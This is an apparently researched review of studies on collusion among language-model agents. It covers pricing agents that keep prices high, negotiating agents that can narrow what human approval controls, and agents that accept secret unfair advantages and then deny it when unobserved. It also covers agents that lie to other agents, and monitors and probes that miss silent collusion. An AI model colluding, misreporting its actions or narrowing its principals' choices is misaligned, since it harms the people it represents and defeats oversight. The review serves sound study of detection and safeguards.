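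These experiments use simple markets, which limits what they can show. Demand usually follows a fixed formula, and no new competitor arrives to undercut everyone. Fish and colleagues acknowledge that their market leaves out many real complications. Small choices in the set-up also change the outcome. For example, in *Smart Agent Based Modelling with LLMs*, Neves and Bussmann (2026) found that the results depended on whether the simulation ran in English or Portuguese.

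Bichler and colleagues found that high prices could depend on how a firm connects the model to its pricing system. Agents that saw the full price history and chose a new price every round could sustain high prices. Others saw only a summary and, every 25 rounds, set the probability that the system would pick each price. Two of these agents moved towards competitive prices. A regulator who checked only the model and its prompt could miss this difference.

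Part of the dispute is about what "collusion" means. Fish and colleagues use "algorithmic collusion" broadly, for high prices that learning algorithms reach without a human designing them to. Bichler and colleagues avoid the term because of its legal meaning. If tacit collusion requires agents to act on how they expect others to react, Calvano and colleagues' algorithms are the clearest example. Language models can keep prices high without instructions to collude, but the reasons seem to vary between models and settings. The agreements in chat channels are easier to classify because the agents' requests to each other are explicit.

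### What the deploying firm could see

A firm that used one of these agents could see its own prices, sales and profits, and usually its rivals' prices. It would not know the competitive benchmark, which the researchers could calculate only because they had written the demand formula. The firm would probably see a steady, high price that earned a good profit as a success.

An agent's notes could give the firm some warning. Lee searched the agents' notes for words such as "collude" and "collusion" and found at least one in 34% of DeepSeek's entries, 23% of Gemini's and 21% of Claude's. But the search found them in only 0.1% of GPT's entries, even though most markets with four GPT agents drifted above the monopoly price.

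*Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) compared the stated reasoning of nine models with their pricing. The most collusive model's reasoning accurately reported its intention to cooperate but misrepresented how it reached its prices. The model whose reasoning best matched its decisions still charged more than the competitive price. Reading an agent's reasoning can therefore sometimes reveal collusion, but cannot rule it out.

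Asking the agent whether it will collude may not help either. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers, it said no. A merchant could accept that answer in good faith, let the same model set prices, and unknowingly charge more than the competitive level.

Most of the firms in these experiments had little commercial reason to object, apart from the risk of breaking competition law. But in 4 of the 20 markets with four Gemini agents, the price stayed at 3.00, and each firm earned less than half the competitive profit. The agents described this as a stable cooperative arrangement, though their operators would have made more profit by ending it.

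Firms can also lose out when their agent keeps the price up for everyone else. Gemini earned less than Claude or DeepSeek in the mixed markets because its partners charged slightly less and took more of the sales. When Fish and colleagues gave two agents different instructions, the one whose instructions mentioned undercutting earned more. A firm that earns less has a reason to investigate, but it may respond by undercutting more often and report nothing to a regulator.

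A simple instruction not to collude might be expensive for firms. When Keppo and colleagues gave it to two patient GPT-5-mini agents, the agents charged about 1.04, barely above cost, and each earned about a tenth of the competitive profit, according to the demand formula. The instruction stopped the high prices, but few firms would keep it in that form.

None of these pricing experiments included a human operator who tried to overrule an agent, so they cannot show whether the agents would have resisted. Another Anthropic experiment is more relevant to who makes the decisions. Anthropic told three agents to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about one another. Many agents sabotaged each other's work, but others negotiated a truce.

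In several runs with Mythos 5, the agents held a contest to decide which programming language to use. The agent working in Rust looked for a test that would seem neutral but favour its own version. The losing agents accepted the result and gave up on what their users had asked for. The agents settled the conflict between their users' instructions by themselves, although in many of the other truces they asked a human to step in.

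## Keeping human approval meaningful when agents negotiate

When two agents negotiate for opposing parties, each person usually sees only the deal the agents bring back. Either person can refuse it, but this gives them less control than it appears to, because a sensible person will accept a poor deal if refusing leads to something worse. The agents can work out beforehand how poor a deal the people will accept.

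### The power to choose the proposal

*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) analysed the same problem in local public spending. In its model, an agenda setter, such as a school superintendent, proposes a budget that voters can only accept or reject. The agenda setter wants to spend as much as possible. If voters reject the budget, spending falls back to a default fixed by law. Voters cannot hold out for the budget they like best, because nobody else can propose it.

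The model also fits the manufacturer and supplier whose agents both score well for closing a deal quickly. Suppose both companies want the parts to arrive on the same date, and let the outcome be the number of days after that date, so the best outcome for both managers is 0. Without a new contract, the parts will arrive 4 days late, so the default is 4. Both agents prefer 3, because that delivery slot takes the least work to arrange.

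If the agents propose 3, both managers accept, because a manager who vetoes gets 4, which is worse. Neither accepting nor vetoing leads to 0, the outcome both companies want.

A veto still protects a person from outcomes worse than the default. If the agents had wanted 6, they could have got only 4, because the managers would have rejected anything later. But a veto can't secure an outcome better than the proposal. The managers keep their formal approval but have lost any say over whether the delay is 0, 1, 2 or 3 days, so this is a case of effective exclusion.

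### A better default or a second proposer

The outcome is the shorter of the delay the agents want and the default delay. If the agents want 3 days, shortening the default from 4 days to 3.5 changes nothing, because they can still get 3. They offer a shorter delay only if the default is below 3 days.

The table shows how different changes affect the result if the managers dislike early and late deliveries equally and pick whichever option is closest to 0.

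| Arrangement | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Default of 4, agents want 3 | 3 |
| Default of 2, agents want 3 | 2 |
| Default of 4, second proposer also wants 3 | 3 |
| Default of 4, second proposer wants 1 | 1 |
| Default of 4, second proposer wants delivery 3 days early | 0 |
| Default of 4, managers can amend the proposal | 0 |

When the second proposer wants early delivery, each side can win only by offering a date closer to 0 than its rival's, so competition pushes both offers to 0. A second proposer that shares the agents' aim makes no difference. An operator who asks another copy of the same model for an alternative, and scores it the same way, may gain nothing.

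A better default can help even if it takes a decision away from the person. Suppose a voter wants a school budget of 10 million and dislikes overspending and underspending equally. If rejection means no budget at all, the official can get 20 million approved. If the law guarantees 6 million without a vote, the official can get at most 14 million. Romer and Rosenthal call it seemingly perverse that a majority of voters may be better off when the official can raise some tax without asking them. For a company, the equivalent is an old contract that renews automatically on decent terms, or a standing offer from another supplier.

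These results are theoretical, and Romer and Rosenthal proposed testing them on school budgets in Oregon, where the legal default varied widely between districts. *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978) found that controlling the agenda alone can be enough to control a group's decision within some range of circumstances, but it did not establish how wide that range is.

Most negotiations are also harder than the delivery example because the two sides want different things. The 0 on the scale then has to represent the best terms the other side would actually accept. A person may not know those terms and will often have to rely on what the agent says they are.

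A neutral intermediary might find them. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026) examines a language model that learns each side's interests from a short conversation and never bargains for either. Such a model could serve as the second proposer. But if it replaced the two agents instead of competing with them, it would have the same monopoly over proposals that they had, and the managers would need a way to amend what it suggested.

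### How agents can narrow the choice further

Romer and Rosenthal assume that voters know exactly what they are voting on and that the official can't change the default. Negotiating agents may face neither limit. An agent that receives five offers can show the manager only one. It can also misdescribe that offer or what happens if the manager refuses it. A manager who believes that the default is 8 days late will accept 6 days, even if the true default is 4.

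Agents can exploit a deadline without lying. If they wait until the other delivery slots are gone, the default really does become 8, and the manager who reads an accurate summary will still accept 6.

A single disloyal or careless agent can make human approval less meaningful. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) tests whether agents stay loyal to the person they represent while talking to someone with opposing interests. In its used-car example, the buyer's side asks for the seller's minimum price and the seller's agent answers, "$12,000." The seller can still refuse an offer of $12,000, but is now unlikely to get a higher one. This is a failure of loyalty rather than collusion, because the agents have made no agreement.

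Agents can also narrow the choice by accident. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market that Microsoft researchers built to study agents buying from other agents. One version had 100 customers and 300 businesses, and a smaller one had 33 and 99. The businesses were restaurants or building contractors, and each customer's agent had to find one that met every requirement at the lowest price. The agent could search, exchange messages with the businesses' agents, receive proposals and pay.

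Across the models, agents chose the first proposal they received 60–100% of the time and rarely chose the third. Even the model that compared proposals most widely, GPT-4.1 in the contractor market, chose the first 60% of the time and the third 13%. Bansal and colleagues estimate that responding first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage.

Taking the first offer does no harm if all the offers are equally good. Customers did worse when their agents had more businesses to choose from, which is a clearer sign of harm. When the number of search results rose from 3 to 100 in the larger restaurant market, the customers' total benefit fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning, and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most of the models contacted only a few of the businesses they found.

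Bansal and colleagues attribute these losses to the agents' mistakes rather than to misaligned incentives. Newer models may well compare offers more carefully. But a customer who saw only the final proposal could not have told whether the agent had weighed a hundred options or stopped at the first, and the same lack of information could conceal a coalition between agents.

### A shared taste for machine-written text

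Agents may also favour other agents as trading partners because of how those agents write. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) asked five language models to choose between two descriptions of the same item, one written by a person and one by a model. The items were 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. The researchers showed each pair in both orders because some models tend to pick whichever text comes first.

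For the products, GPT-4 first extracted the facts from the human advertisement, and each model then wrote a new advertisement from those facts. This makes it less likely that the machine-written version won because it contained better information. The comparison is less controlled for the film summaries, which the models wrote from only the title and year.

To check whether the machine-written text was simply better, Laurito and colleagues gave human research assistants the same choice. The table shows how often each group chose the machine-written version.

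| Items | GPT-4's text: people | GPT-4's text: models | GPT-3.5's text: people | GPT-3.5's text: models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 36% | 89% | 29% | 66% |
| Papers | 61% | 78% | 49% | 60% |
| Films | 58% | 70% | 57% | 56% |

The gap is very large for products and disappears for films described by GPT-3.5. Only 13 people took part, with six judging each kind of item, so the human figures are rough. In *Reply to Yu et al*, Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025) agree that the comparison should be repeated with larger and more varied groups, and that the models may be reacting to writing style rather than to who wrote the text. They still consider this a fault, because a well-written description is poor evidence that a product is good.

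A model does not seem to favour its own writing in particular. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed 21,828 of the choices. Models chose their own text about 2 percentage points more often than expected, after allowing for how much judges in general liked each model's text and how much each judge liked machine-written text. The margin of error ran from −1 to 5 points, so the true figure could be zero. A preference of 5 points would almost certainly have shown up. An operator therefore can't remove the bias towards machine-written text by using a different model from the other side's.

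This bias is not evidence of an agreement between the models. The model that wrote a description gained nothing when another model chose it, and the choice was not part of an exchange. The bias still matters because it can exclude the proposer most likely to be independent of the agents. If a small supplier writes its own offer and the buyer's agent favors polished machine-written ones, the buyer may never see the supplier's offer.

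### Whether competing agents will team up

Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, tested something closer to a side deal. They offered agents in competitive games a secret advantage shared with one other player, either a private channel or a set of private hints, and told them it was unfair to the others. An agent that accepted the offer chose a partner, and the advantage took effect only if that partner also agreed.

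Ten of the twelve models accepted both advantages at least 98% of the time. Only Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always refused.

The researchers then let four small open models use the advantages in games. In one game, players lay cards face down and say what they are, and the next player can challenge the claim. Agents with a private channel told each other their cards and promised not to challenge each other. Their challenge rate fell from 98% to 31%, and their average score rose from about 10 points to 32.

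Claude Sonnet 4.5 blocked most of the alliances that GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 tried to form, because both usually chose it as their partner and it refused. GPT-4.1 accepted every offer, but only 30% of its private channels and 3% of its private hints became active. For DeepSeek-R1, the figures were 23% and 5%.

This protection depended on which agent was asked. Each player had three possible partners, so an agent choosing at random would have picked the one that refused only a third of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash nearly always asked GPT-4.1 for the private hints, and 97% of its attempts succeeded. In a longer game, a rejected agent could also ask another player. A negotiation between two agents is safer in this respect, because if one refuses a side deal, the other has no alternative partner.

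But the refusals depended on wording that an agent proposing a side deal has no reason to use. When Zeng and Rudzicz described the same private channel neutrally, without calling it unfair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it every time and Qwen2.5-72B accepted it 58% of the time. Four newer models, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5, also accepted it every time.

The games also leave out the people whom negotiating agents represent. The advantage harmed rival players, and nobody tested whether an agent would accept an advantage that harmed its own operator. Some models were less willing to accept the advantage once the instructions no longer told them to maximise their score. GPT-4.1's acceptance of the hints fell from 100% to 14%, though it still always accepted the channel.

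### Evidence from real trades

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) comes closer to ordinary commerce. In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees let Claude agents buy and sell their belongings for a week. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees then exchanged the goods. No person approved any deal or intervened in the bargaining. Anthropic says it does not recommend this arrangement for real use.

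Anthropic also ran three simulated versions of the market. In two of them, it randomly gave some people the smaller model Haiku 4.5 instead of Opus 4.5. On average, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku did and bought for $2.45 less, in a market where the median price was $12. Opus sold a broken bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold it for $38. Yet people with Haiku and people with Opus rated the fairness of their deals almost identically. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one of these two markets and Opus in the other, 11 preferred their Haiku results.

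People failed to notice a disadvantage that nobody had tried to hide, so their satisfaction is weak evidence that an agent has served them well. Telling agents to bargain hard didn't measurably improve prices once Anthropic adjusted for the higher asking prices of the people who gave that instruction.

Anthropic does not report any side deals in this market. A limited search for field evidence found no documented case of two agents making a deal against both of the people they represented. This is weak evidence of how often such deals happen, because few companies yet let agents negotiate with each other, and each person normally hears only their own agent's account.

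### Checking that approval has an effect

A simple check is whether the person saw the offers that the agent rejected. An auditor can compare the offers the agent received with those it showed the person, and request quotes from a few businesses the agent never contacted. The auditor needs the original messages for the comparison, because agents can misreport what they did. When Zeng and Rudzicz asked their four newer models about a secret advantage the models had accepted, three sometimes denied accepting it. Nearly all the denials came when the models had been told that the observer could not check the record.

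The person also has to be able to reopen the terms. A "reject" button is not enough if it only brings back the default. To test this, the auditor can have a manager ask for one specific change, such as delivery two days earlier, and trace whether the request reaches the other company and whether a person there sees it. The person must be able to reopen the terms before the agents make a binding commitment, because one company usually can't undo that alone.

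People tire of repeated requests, so asking them to approve more steps won't keep their approval meaningful. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* describes a coding tool that can instead show the user a whole plan to edit before work begins, and the user can still interrupt the work later. A negotiating agent's plan could set out the acceptable terms, the companies to contact and what happens if talks fail. The manager would still need to see the offers that come in after approving the plan, because nobody can know them in advance.

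The record should also count how often the final terms moved towards what the manager asked for, to show whether the manager has ever improved an outcome. Counting vetoes is misleading, because a manager who rejects every proposal in the delivery example gets 4 every time. If the terms never moved that way in 100 deals, the manager's requests probably succeed in fewer than about 3% of deals. A count of zero is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the manager is being shut out, because the agents might already be bringing back excellent deals.

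To tell the two apart, the operator can pick some deals at random and have the manager write down the desired terms before seeing any proposal. Someone outside the agents' control then offers those terms to the other company. If the other company often accepts terms better than the ones the agents brought back, the usual approvals were not protecting the manager's company.

The two managers can also talk to each other directly. In the delivery example, each agent might have told its own manager that the other company insisted on 3. If the managers called each other, they would learn that both companies wanted 0.

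## Testing and monitoring for collusion

To test for collusion, an auditor needs a way to measure it and a baseline from agents that are not colluding. In a simulation, the auditor can write the scoring rule and rerun the same task without the collusion. A deployed system may have neither a clear measure nor a baseline, so auditors look for signs of collusion in prices, messages and the models' internal activity.

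### Defining collusion by who gains and who loses

Rose and colleagues explain that people usually take collusion to involve a secret agreement, an intention to work together, and a benefit to the colluders at someone else's expense. *Defining and Mitigating Collusion in Multi-Agent Systems* (Foxabbott, Deverett and colleagues, 2023) proposes a general definition that requires only a benefit at someone else's expense, because the victims suffer the same harm whether or not the agents hide their collusion or intend it.

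Their definition compares two ways in which a group of agents could behave, π and π′. Let U be the total payoff that an agent can expect. Then π′ is weakly collusive relative to π if there are at least two colluders and at least one victim such that

U(π′) > U(π) for every colluder, and U(π′) < U(π) for every victim.

It is strongly collusive if π and π′ are also both Nash equilibria. Zeng and Rudzicz use the weak definition for their games, so they can identify collusion from the scores without judging intent.

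Rose and colleagues object that this definition assumes every agent has known payoffs, while language models may not have consistent preferences. The definition also requires the victim to be a player in the game. In the attack on Hugging Face, no participating agent ended up worse off, so an auditor would have to add the company to the game and invent payoffs for it.

Under their own definition, agents collude if they communicate and then take actions that the platform's operator considers harmful. Watching what another agent did counts as communication, so the definition can cover tacit collusion. Ideally they would also require that the communication caused the harm, but checking this means rerunning events without the messages, which is rarely possible outside a simulation. Without that requirement, the definition also covers agents that communicated but would have done the same harm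 anyway.

In *Colosseum*, Nakamura and colleagues need only the operator's score, which a collusive coalition lowers by at least Δ compared with normal operation.

### An example with three agents

Suppose agents A, B and C divide up software tickets. The table shows how many points each agent would add to the operator's score by taking each ticket. Each agent takes one ticket, and if two agents take the same one, neither adds any points.

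| Ticket | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Login | 7 | 2 | 12 |
| Search | 5 | 7 | 3 |
| Payments | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| Documentation | 1 | 1 | 2 |

In normal operation, A takes search, B takes payments and C takes login. The total is 5 + 5 + 12 = 22, which is the best possible.

Now suppose that A and B form a coalition to raise their own points. A takes login and B takes search, so each adds 7 instead of 5. They also falsely tell C that payments is already taken, so C settles for documentation and adds 2. The total falls to 16. The overall regret, the gap between this total and the best possible total, is 22 − 16 = 6.

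Coalition advantage shows who bore the loss. It is the average regret of the agents outside the coalition minus the average regret of those inside it. An agent's own regret is how much more it could have added by choosing differently while the others kept their tickets. A and B could not have added more, so their regret is 0. C could have taken payments and added 6 instead of 2, so its regret is 4. The coalition advantage is therefore 4 − 0 = 4.

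An auditor needs both measures. In this example, coalition advantage reveals the lie, but only overall regret reveals that A and B took tickets they should have left for others. If A and B take the same two tickets but do not lie to C, then C takes payments and the total is 20. The overall regret is 2, but the coalition advantage is zero because C made the best of what was left.

A and B collude in both versions under Foxabbott and colleagues' definition, since they gain and C loses. The honest version is strongly collusive because no agent can do better by switching tickets on its own. The version with the lie is only weakly collusive because C would gain by switching to payments, but it harms the operator three times as much. "Strong" refers to how stable the collusion is, not how much harm it does.

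The numbers would be the same if C had overlooked the payments ticket, so an auditor has to compare them with numbers from runs in which the same agents had no opportunity to collude.

### What happened when two agents got a private channel

Nakamura and colleagues built that comparison into three simulated tasks. In the hospital task, department agents schedule patients through their treatment, and a provisioner agent moves scarce supplies around. In the software task, each agent knows its own skills and free hours and claims at most one ticket. In the meeting task, agents look for times when the most people can attend. The agents exchange messages for several rounds and then act.

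For the main test, the researchers gave two randomly chosen agents a private channel alongside the public one. The instructions contained no hint of collusion. The researchers ran 19 models with and without the private channel, from the same ten random starting points. Another model, GPT-5.4, read the messages and rated them for collusion from 0 to 5. In further runs, the researchers told the two agents to maximise their joint reward.

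| Compared with runs without the channel | Private channel only | Channel and instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Models with a higher coalition advantage | 11 of 19 (57.89%) | 15 of 19 (78.95%) |
| Models whose judge score rose by at least 1 | 2 of 19 (10.53%) | 15 of 19 (78.95%) |

Nakamura and colleagues conclude that most models have a propensity to collude when given such a channel, but 11 out of 19 is close to what chance would produce. If the channel had no effect, each model would be about as likely to come out above zero as below it, and 11 or more would come out above zero roughly 32% of the time. The result for instructed agents is stronger evidence of an effect, since 15 or more would come out above zero by chance only about 1% of the time.

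The significance tests in the paper's appendix support the same conclusion. Averaged over the 19 models, the private channel raised coalition advantage by 0.31, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.52 to 1.19, so the true effect could easily be zero. It raised the judge's score by 0.51, with an interval from 0.35 to 0.71, which is very unlikely to be chance. The channel therefore changed what the agents wrote, with no detectable change in what they did. This is the opposite of how the main results describe the uninstructed behaviour, which is as mostly hidden collusion, visible in actions and not in messages.

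Even the change in messages may be weak evidence of collusion. On one of the judge's three rating scales, a score of 2 means mild coordination that could be normal cooperation. Two agents sensibly dividing their work in private could therefore raise the average. To check the judge, three people rated 36 transcripts. The judge agreed with any two of them about as well as the third person did. The people agreed fairly well on whether collusion had occurred, but less well on whether agents had planned to deceive or manipulate others.

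The researchers then tested one model, GPT-4.1-mini, from 50 starting points instead of ten. The private channel raised its coalition advantage by 2.18, with an interval from 0.07 to 4.30. This estimate is probably too high because they picked the model for its large effect in the main test, and they call it exploratory. Some models may well exploit a private channel without being told to, but this experiment does not show that most do.

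### Collusion on paper

Agents sometimes planned to collude and then failed to do it, which Nakamura and colleagues call "collusion on paper". Kimi K2 agents instructed to collude discussed their plans but gained little. To test whether other agents had taken the good tickets first, the researchers let the colluders choose before everyone else. The colluders still passed over better tickets and gained no significant advantage.

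In their slides about the work, *Cooperative AI seminar*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues list Kimi K2 among the models for which the judge reported collusion that the models' actions did not support. For GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the judge missed collusion that showed up in the regret figures.

A failed plan to collude does the operator no immediate harm, but it shows that the agents were willing, and a more capable model might carry out the same plan. An operator who waited for the score to fall would miss that warning.

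### Agents that control what others need

In the hospital task, the harm from collusion depended heavily on which agents colluded. The provisioner has high leverage because every department needs the supplies it controls. When the researchers told coalitions to sabotage the hospital even at their own expense, those that included the provisioner raised overall regret to between 0.16 and 0.30, on a scale where 0 is the best possible result. Coalitions of department agents alone reached 0.13 to 0.20 with GPT models. With Kimi K2 they reached 0.07, no worse than some honest teams.

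The difference was larger when coalitions tried to benefit themselves. Coalitions that included the provisioner did well for their members and usually had a positive coalition advantage. Overall regret stayed between 0.04 and 0.09, about the same as for honest teams, so an operator watching only the hospital's total score would have missed them. Strictly applied, Nakamura and colleagues' own definition also excludes these coalitions, because it requires the score to fall.

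An auditor with limited time should look first at the agents that others depend on, and measure both the total benefit and how it is shared.

### Two safeguards that Colosseum tested

The first safeguard was an AI monitor that read the private channel and posted any collusion it found on the public board. The researchers tested it on pairs of GPT-5.4-mini agents that they had told to collude, in 40 runs with the monitor and 40 without it. The monitor reduced the coalition advantage from 3.80 to 0.42. The confidence interval for the reduction was wide, from 0.71 to 6.06, but excluded zero.

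However, the monitor had instructions to flag any private agreement about who would take which task, whatever the effect on others. It would therefore also flag two agents that were only avoiding duplicate work. Since every pair in the test was trying to collude, the result does not show how often the monitor would flag honest agents.

The researchers also tried giving agents a reliable record to check. In the meeting task, some agents spread a false claim that a colleague was away all week, and the more agents repeated it, the more the others believed it. Agents accepted the claim in 8 of 40 cases when they had no record, but never when they could see an unalterable record of the colleague's real availability. This safeguard works without identifying the coalition, but only for claims that agents can check against a correct record.

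### What these measurements leave out

All of *Colosseum*'s measures depend on a known scoring rule that can credit each agent with its share of the result, which few real workplaces have. The auditors also knew which agents were in the coalition, whereas an investigator usually has to work that out. Each task ends after one round of actions, so the experiment provides little evidence about favours repaid weeks later.

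Most teams consisted of copies of one model, and only six models ran in all three tasks. Larger models tended to gain less from the private channel than smaller ones. The channel also gave two agents more opportunity to communicate, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of secrecy from that of extra communication. High regret shows that the operator got a worse outcome than it could have, but because no operator in these simulations tried to overrule the agents, it does not show that the operator had lost control.

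### Screening prices for signs of a cartel

Competition authorities have to find cartels without knowing the members or the competitive price. *Mapping Human Anti-Collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) lists monitoring and auditing among the human anti-collusion tools that could be applied to AI agents. One such tool is a variance screen, which flags prices that hardly change.

Unusually steady prices can be a sign of collusion. Competing sellers adjust their prices as costs and demand change, but cartel members have a reason to avoid changes, since they must coordinate each one and it could look like cheating. To compare markets, an analyst divides the standard deviation of each market's prices by their mean. Suppose one market has weekly prices of 1.40, 1.52, 1.45 and 1.51, and another has 1.80, 1.81, 1.79 and 1.80. The ratio is about 3.3% in the first and 0.4% in the second,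 so the second market deserves a closer look.

Steady prices may be a less reliable sign of collusion when AI agents set them. In Keppo and colleagues' experiments, prices set by two agents became stable at both competitive and high levels, so a screen for low price variance would have flagged the competitive pair as well as the high-priced one. Such a screen could also miss a working cartel that has occasional price wars, as in Green and Porter's model.

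Comparing a market with its own past is more informative, as in the study of German petrol stations before and after they adopted pricing software. An auditor who controls one of the agents can then force that agent to cut its price, as Calvano and colleagues did.

The same approach can work without prices. If six agents took six tickets at random, any given pair would get the two easiest in one round out of 15, or about twice in 30 rounds. A pair that got them ten times would stand out. They might just have the right skills for those tickets, so the operator would need to check that before accusing them of collusion.

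### Comparing messages with actions

An operator who can read the agents' messages can check whether their actions match what they wrote. If agents agree to leave the slow tickets for others and then do so, that is good evidence of collusion. A suspicious pattern of actions with no such message is harder to interpret, because it could come from hidden coordination, shared training or poor judgement.

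In *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, Mohsin and Rahman (2026) tried to find the most that a reader of public messages could detect. They simulated committees of three to eight agents that discussed a case for four rounds and then voted. In 1,000 of these committees, some agents had private instructions to push the option that the evidence did not support. In 57% of those 1,000 committees, none of the colluding agents publicly argued for that option before the vote.

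The researchers then labelled each message's position and trained a classifier on the labels. At a threshold set to flag 1% of honest committees, the classifier caught only 5% of the attempts. Most of the silent attempts failed, so the missed cases were often the less harmful ones. But even a perfect reading of the agents' stated positions could not have caught them.

A monitor can perform very well in tests on finished cases and still be no use to an operator who wants to step in before the vote. For example, a simple rule that flags any committee with a vote for the wrong option separates successful collusion from honest committees almost perfectly after the vote, but detects nothing before it.

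Two studies reached different results on how openly agents collude when nobody has told them to. Both used the game in which agents approve each other's work without the required log. Rose and colleagues ran it with Qwen3 and searched the agents' justifications and reflections, but not the channel. They found explicit collusive reasoning in only 2 of 229 collusive rounds. Mohsin and Rahman used transcripts from the original experiment and report that agents often said in the channel what they were doing. A classifier that only counted words also did well on those transcripts. An operator should therefore collect all of an agent's text before concluding that it never mentioned colluding.

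### Reading the activity inside a model

A language model produces large sets of numbers, called activations, as it processes text. A probe is a small classifier trained to recognise a pattern in these activations. In principle, a probe could detect a colluding agent whose messages look innocent.

Rose and colleagues trained probes on committees of four agents, two of which had instructions to collude, then applied the probes to other tasks without retraining. They combined the four agents' scores in several ways, such as taking the highest score or comparing the top two with the rest. They report accuracy as AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen collusive case scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

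The best methods scored 1.00 on new committee cases with all four models tested, and 0.99 to 1.00 on a card game in which colluders signalled through ordinary table talk. On six more varied tasks, including code review and news writing, the best average for each model ranged from 0.72 to 0.93. The best method differed between models, and an operator would not know in advance which one to use.

A method can be good at ranking collusive runs above honest ones and still miss many of them when few false alarms are allowed. On the varied tasks, the best method for Llama 3.1 70B caught only 38% of collusive runs at a threshold that allowed 1% false alarms. That figure is rough because there were at most 36 honest runs, so a single false alarm would have been nearly 3%. The probes also did worse on these tasks in committees of eight, with average scores between 0.42 and 0.74.

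### Whether probes detect the decision to collude

In Rose and colleagues' main tests, every colluder had instructions to collude and no honest agent did, so a probe could succeed by recognising the instructions. Mohsin and Rahman tested for this by adding agents that received the same instructions but refused to follow them.

A probe trained in the usual way could not tell these refusers from colluders (AUROC 0.46). Including refusers in the training raised the score to 1.00. The researchers then removed the instructions and private messages from the text and ran the same public messages through the model again. The score fell to 0.61, which suggests that the probe had relied mostly on the instructions. In three repeats with other models or another task, it fell to between 0.75 and 0.80. The shortened text was unlike anything in the probe's training, which may explain part of the fall.

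Another detector, which looks for agents whose activations differ from normal, did no better at telling colluders from refusers. Mohsin and Rahman's reconstruction of it flagged 88% of colluders and 85% of refusers, so an operator who relied on it would have punished most of the agents that refused a bad instruction.

The decision to join or refuse does seem to leave some trace. The researchers gave other agents the instructions and told them that joining was optional. A probe trained to separate the agents that joined from those that refused scored 0.98 on new cases and 0.73 when the instructions were removed. It was weaker as an alarm, catching at most 45% of attempts at a 1% false alarm rate. Training it on more examples did not help.

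A probe that recognises instructions can still be useful when the operator cannot see them, for example because an outsider slipped them into an agent's input. Mohsin and Rahman also trained a collusive goal directly into a model, so that no text mentioned it. Their probe's scores separated those agents from honest ones almost perfectly, but at the threshold chosen for the earlier tests, it also flagged 21% to 28% of honest runs. Even switching between the committee and code-review tasks raised the false-alarm rate from the intended 1% to 2.5% or 4%. An operator would need to reset the threshold using honest runs from its own system.

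Neither study found that probes work well on collusion when nobody had told the agents to collude. On the work-approval game, Rose and colleagues' best method scored 0.73, while three of their five methods and Mohsin and Rahman's probe did no better than guessing. The game is an imperfect test because many of the agents may have learned a bad habit without coordinating. But OpenAI had not told its agents to collude in July 2026 either, so the results on instructed agents are weak evidence of how well a probe would have detected that group.

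Probes also require access to a model's activations. The model's developer has this access, as does a company running an open model on its own computers, but a company using a closed model over the internet usually doesn't. In a negotiation, each side could at best probe its own agent.

### Spotting the moment an agent gives in

A monitor can also watch for the step before collusion, when one agent talks another into breaking its operator's rules. In *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, Raghav (2026) simulated six workplaces in which one agent held a secret and a colleague kept asking for it, for up to 20 rounds. The agent often refused several times before giving in.

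A probe read the agent's activations just before each reply. With the threshold set to flag 5% of harmless replies, it caught 82% of the replies that leaked the secret. An AI monitor that read the conversation but had not been trained on this task caught 26%.

However, most of the difference came from training. A simple classifier trained on the words in the same conversations had an AUROC of 0.96, against 0.98 for the probe. A company without access to activations might therefore get most of the benefit from a text classifier, if it has labelled examples and the warning signs appear in the text. Raghav also found that the probe flagged disclosures the operator had allowed. It seemed to detect that the agent was about to reveal something, rather than whether doing so would break a rule.

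### How many alarms are real

Even an accurate monitor raises mostly false alarms if collusion is rare. Suppose 1% of 10,000 interactions are collusive, and a monitor detects 90% of those but flags 5% of honest interactions. It flags 90 of the 100 collusive interactions and 495 of the 9,900 honest ones, so only 90 of its 585 alarms, or about 15%, are real.

If p is the share of interactions that are collusive, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

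pd / (pd + (1 − p)f).

In this example, more than half of the alarms would be real only if the false-positive rate, f, were below about 0.9%. If only one interaction in 1,000 were collusive, less than 2% of the original monitor's alarms would be real.

The next table applies the formula to published results, assuming that 1% of cases are collusive. For Raghav's probe, a case is a single reply.

| Monitor | Detected | False alarms | Alarms that are real |
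|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 90% | 5% | 15% |
| Raghav, replies that leak a secret | 82% | 5% | 14% |
| Rose and colleagues, varied tasks | 38% | 1% | 28% |
| Mohsin and Rahman, probe trained on decisions | 45% | 1% | 31% |
| Mohsin and Rahman, probe that mostly reads instructions | 86% | 1% | 46% |
| The same probe with a stricter threshold | 70% | 0.1% | 88% |

In this table, lowering the false-alarm rate has a larger effect than raising the detection rate. Per 10,000 interactions, the stricter threshold misses 16 more collusive cases but raises about 89 fewer false alarms. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed case does and how long people take to investigate an alarm.

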